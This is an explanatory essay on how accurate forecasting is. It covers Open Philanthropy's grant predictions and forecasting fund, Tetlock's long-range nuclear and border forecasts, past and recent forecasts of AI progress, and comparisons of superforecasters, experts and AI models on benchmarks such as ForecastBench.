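A more serious problem is that investigators usually chose, made and scored their own predictions. They could pick easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous ones, perhaps without noticing. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because the grants might be renewed, so the scored ones may not be typical. Only 2% of predictions were about something bad happening, too few to test whether staff are too optimistic about their grants.

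Selection probably also explains why longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless. Only 13% of the predictions were about outcomes four or more years away.

It isn't clear how much the forecasts influenced grants. When a reader asked, Prieto wasn't sure but guessed that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among several. Some staff saw little value in writing forecasts, partly because they seemed disconnected from decisions. The Brier score gives a trivial prediction the same weight as one the whole grant depends on.

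### The forecasting grant programme

Open Philanthropy also paid for other people's forecasting, at first through Muehlhauser's AI governance team. In *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting had become its own grantmaking area, with Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto as its full-time staff. They also took over the funder's internal forecasting. Earlier grants included about $8 million to a University of Maryland laboratory for two forecasting platforms, $8.5 million to Metaculus, and more than $6 million to the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist.

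Many comments on the announcement were sceptical. One reader had yet to see a robust case that forecasting was an effective use of charitable money, and worried that it appealed to people who like games. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought that the platforms the funder had supported had little visible impact for their cost. Others replied that forecasts of AI progress had already changed the way many donors spent their money.

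The programme lasted a little over two years. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million in the last funding round, according to its *Request for Proposals*, mainly on AI systems that make forecasts or help people use them. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, the funder told applicants that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. It still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for AI, and its grantmakers still often put probabilities on the outcomes of their grants. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a former top-ranked user of the prediction platform Manifold argues that donors should stop supporting the field.

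### Compared with the post's three steps

For its own grants, Open Philanthropy took only the first of the three steps in Muehlhauser's 2021 post, which was to measure accuracy. It didn't pass the questions to the people with the best records, and it couldn't combine forecasts because only the person who knew the grant best answered each question.

Prieto gives practical reasons for this. Much of the information is confidential, outsiders would need long briefings from investigators who have little time, and pestering grantees for results could damage relationships. Lifland guesses that superforecasters would be significantly worse than grantmakers at predicting how a grant will turn out, which fits what Tetlock said about insiders in 2016. But Tetlock had also recommended averaging colleagues' judgments, which wouldn't have required outsiders.

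Open Philanthropy did use outside forecasters for questions that didn't depend on private knowledge of a grant. In 2019, for example, it commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023) reviewed those forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

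## Does the method work for long-range questions and for AI?

One of Muehlhauser's main examples is whether China will invade Taiwan in the next decade. If superforecasters put the chance at 10%, he writes, you can be pretty confident that the odds are close to 10%. The tournament offers little support for that, because most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser admits in a footnote that nobody knows how well the method, or any other kind of human judgment, works on longer-range questions. He suspects that superforecasters would stay well calibrated even if their resolution was weak, because if they couldn't tell which events would happen, they would know this and avoid extreme probabilities.

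### Why old forecasts teach so little

For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser had already searched for studies that checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and had commissioned a new one. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser hired found two sources on city populations, but neither had figures for that year.

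Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. A high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy, so a fair test compares the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the trend. Muehlhauser seldom found such a comparison. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises had checked how the forecasts turned out, so the forecasters may have had little reason to aim for accuracy.

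Tetlock's older research, the basis of *Expert Political Judgment*, avoided most of these problems. He asked for numerical probabilities on precise questions, some of them about events 10 or 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less at longer range than he had assumed, although people often cite the book as evidence that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. In 2019, the 25-year forecasts had not yet come due.

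### The 25-year forecasts

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, and the researchers thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding", without which they might never have written the paper.

In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of about 20 countries was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he put similar questions to 34 people and added questions about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were highly educated generalists. They spent about a minute on each country.

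This table shows their Brier scores on Open Philanthropy's scale of 0 to 1 (lower is better). The base-rate column shows the score from assigning every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
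| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with distance, but even at 25 years both groups beat the base rate on both subjects.

The forecasters were well calibrated. With the three time horizons combined, the calibration error was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, which means a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. At 25 years, forecasters on average overestimated the risk of nuclear proliferation by 6 points and underestimated the risk of border changes by 3 points.

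Resolution was higher than Muehlhauser's hunch would suggest. The nuclear specialists achieved 59% of the highest possible resolution and the other groups achieved 26 to 30%, compared with 15% for Open Philanthropy's grant predictions. But the comparison favors Tetlock's forecasters, because his list included countries such as Sweden that were fairly easy to rule out.

These results support the hunch only weakly. Nobody had picked these forecasters for their accuracy, so they weren't superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance". About 65% of the answers were zero, and the nuclear results depend on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

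Averaging several people's forecasts helped most on 25-year questions, so the last of Muehlhauser's three steps seems to work at long range. Selecting people by their track record is harder, since no organisation can wait 25 years to find out who forecasts well. The organisation would have to assume that people who are accurate over months are also accurate over decades, and these data can't show whether they are.

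People also tend to get the arithmetic of long-range questions wrong. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula.

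A good record can also be misleading about rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had. A single outcome can't show whose estimate was closer to the real risk.

### Past forecasts of AI

Open Philanthropy especially wanted long-range forecasts of AI, to help it judge the risks from advanced systems. People often argued that researchers had repeatedly overhyped AI, so current forecasts were probably also too optimistic. For a 2016 study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions.

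Some early forecasts about AI were optimistic. In 1962, the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 59% expected computers with adult human intelligence by 2022.

But some of the most famous examples are misleading. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage, he expected people to keep their economic advantage in many jobs, including some manual and face-to-face work. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

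Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI was at its peak from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts talked about it as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. One main period of overoptimism about human-level AI is weak evidence that later forecasters would make the same mistake.

### The Metaculus and Hypermind questions

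Open Philanthropy also paid for new forecasts. Its $121,124 contract with Hypermind was for a tournament run with Metaculus on four themes: computing hardware, performance on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), research trends and economic impact. The contracts date from March 2021, but Prieto writes that Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019. He may have meant a separate series of AI questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020.

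By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts, using the site's combined forecast at the time each question closed. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions whose answer is a number or a date. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the question's range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The questions may have been unusually hard, or forecasters may have put less effort into them, despite prize money.

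Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. Prieto doubted that all the measures were very informative about AI. The computing questions relied on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over a few months may depend on conference deadlines.

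Forecasts were about as accurate when questions closed roughly two years before the answer as when they closed less than a year before. This is mildly encouraging for ten-year forecasts, but two years is a much shorter span.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants discussed the questions over four months and tried to persuade each other. They made their last updates on 31 October, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a month before ChatGPT came out.

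The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. The table shows the probability that each group assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
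| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it much more. These four results aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have missed all of them.

The experts also expected faster progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better record on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that case.

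Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. People's short-run accuracy also did not predict how large they thought the long-run risks to humanity were. The tournament was partly meant to show whose views on existential risk deserve more trust, but it has not yet done that.

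People who already expected rapid AI progress have forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed 421 responses to a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Respondents were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62% against an actual 82%) and a little too high for a software test (88% against 80.9%).

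Their forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

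Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

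The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

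Todd's review is informal and includes his own forecasts, but its main result matches that of the institute's tournament. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything, though. Todd thinks most were right to expect AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### Specialists or generalists?

The best evidence for specialists comes from the nuclear forecasts. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues compare how well specialists and generalists ranked the countries. Given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, the specialists would rank the pair correctly about 97% of the time, and the generalists 89%. On average, the specialists gave North Korea a 72% chance and the generalists 52%.

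The specialists raised fewer false alarms than the generalists, even though specialists have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers they study. When they put the chance of a country getting nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. One specialist reasoned in 1997 that many countries could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them. The same specialist thought North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later.

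Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, suggests that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that aren't obvious to outsiders. Building a bomb requires known steps, whereas borders change for many different reasons. If Treisman is right, AI specialists should have a bigger advantage in forecasting benchmarks, which often follow steady trends, than in forecasting how society will respond to AI. The existing results don't test this directly.

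One reason to use generalists is that a client can bring them almost any question without first finding the right specialist. They were also as accurate in the 2022 tournament as experts working in their own fields, and Arb Research's review found little sign of a large gap. For AI, the recent record is a good reason to give specialists extra weight, but combining forecasts may matter more than which group makes them. Taking the median forecast in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of superforecasters and experts differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

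### AI systems as forecasters

The post advises organisations to hire people with proven forecasting records, and AI systems now compete with those people. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. By July 2026, the institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

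Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute has to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes. The questions taken from prediction markets have another problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that, by August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. A tie on those questions may be weak evidence of whether either side can find something the market has missed.

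Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still hold the top four places on the combined leaderboard, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

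Selecting forecasters seems to matter for AI too. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so an organisation that replaces people with AI still has to find out which systems are accurate.

Hiring human forecasters is now harder to justify for ordinary short-range questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and he judges that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on these questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argues for using superforecasters and AI together.

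Alexander's first open problem is whether AI can answer conditional questions, the kind Muehlhauser recommended to organisations choosing between two decisions. Human accuracy on these questions is also hard to measure, because the organisation makes only one of the decisions and never learns what the other would have led to.
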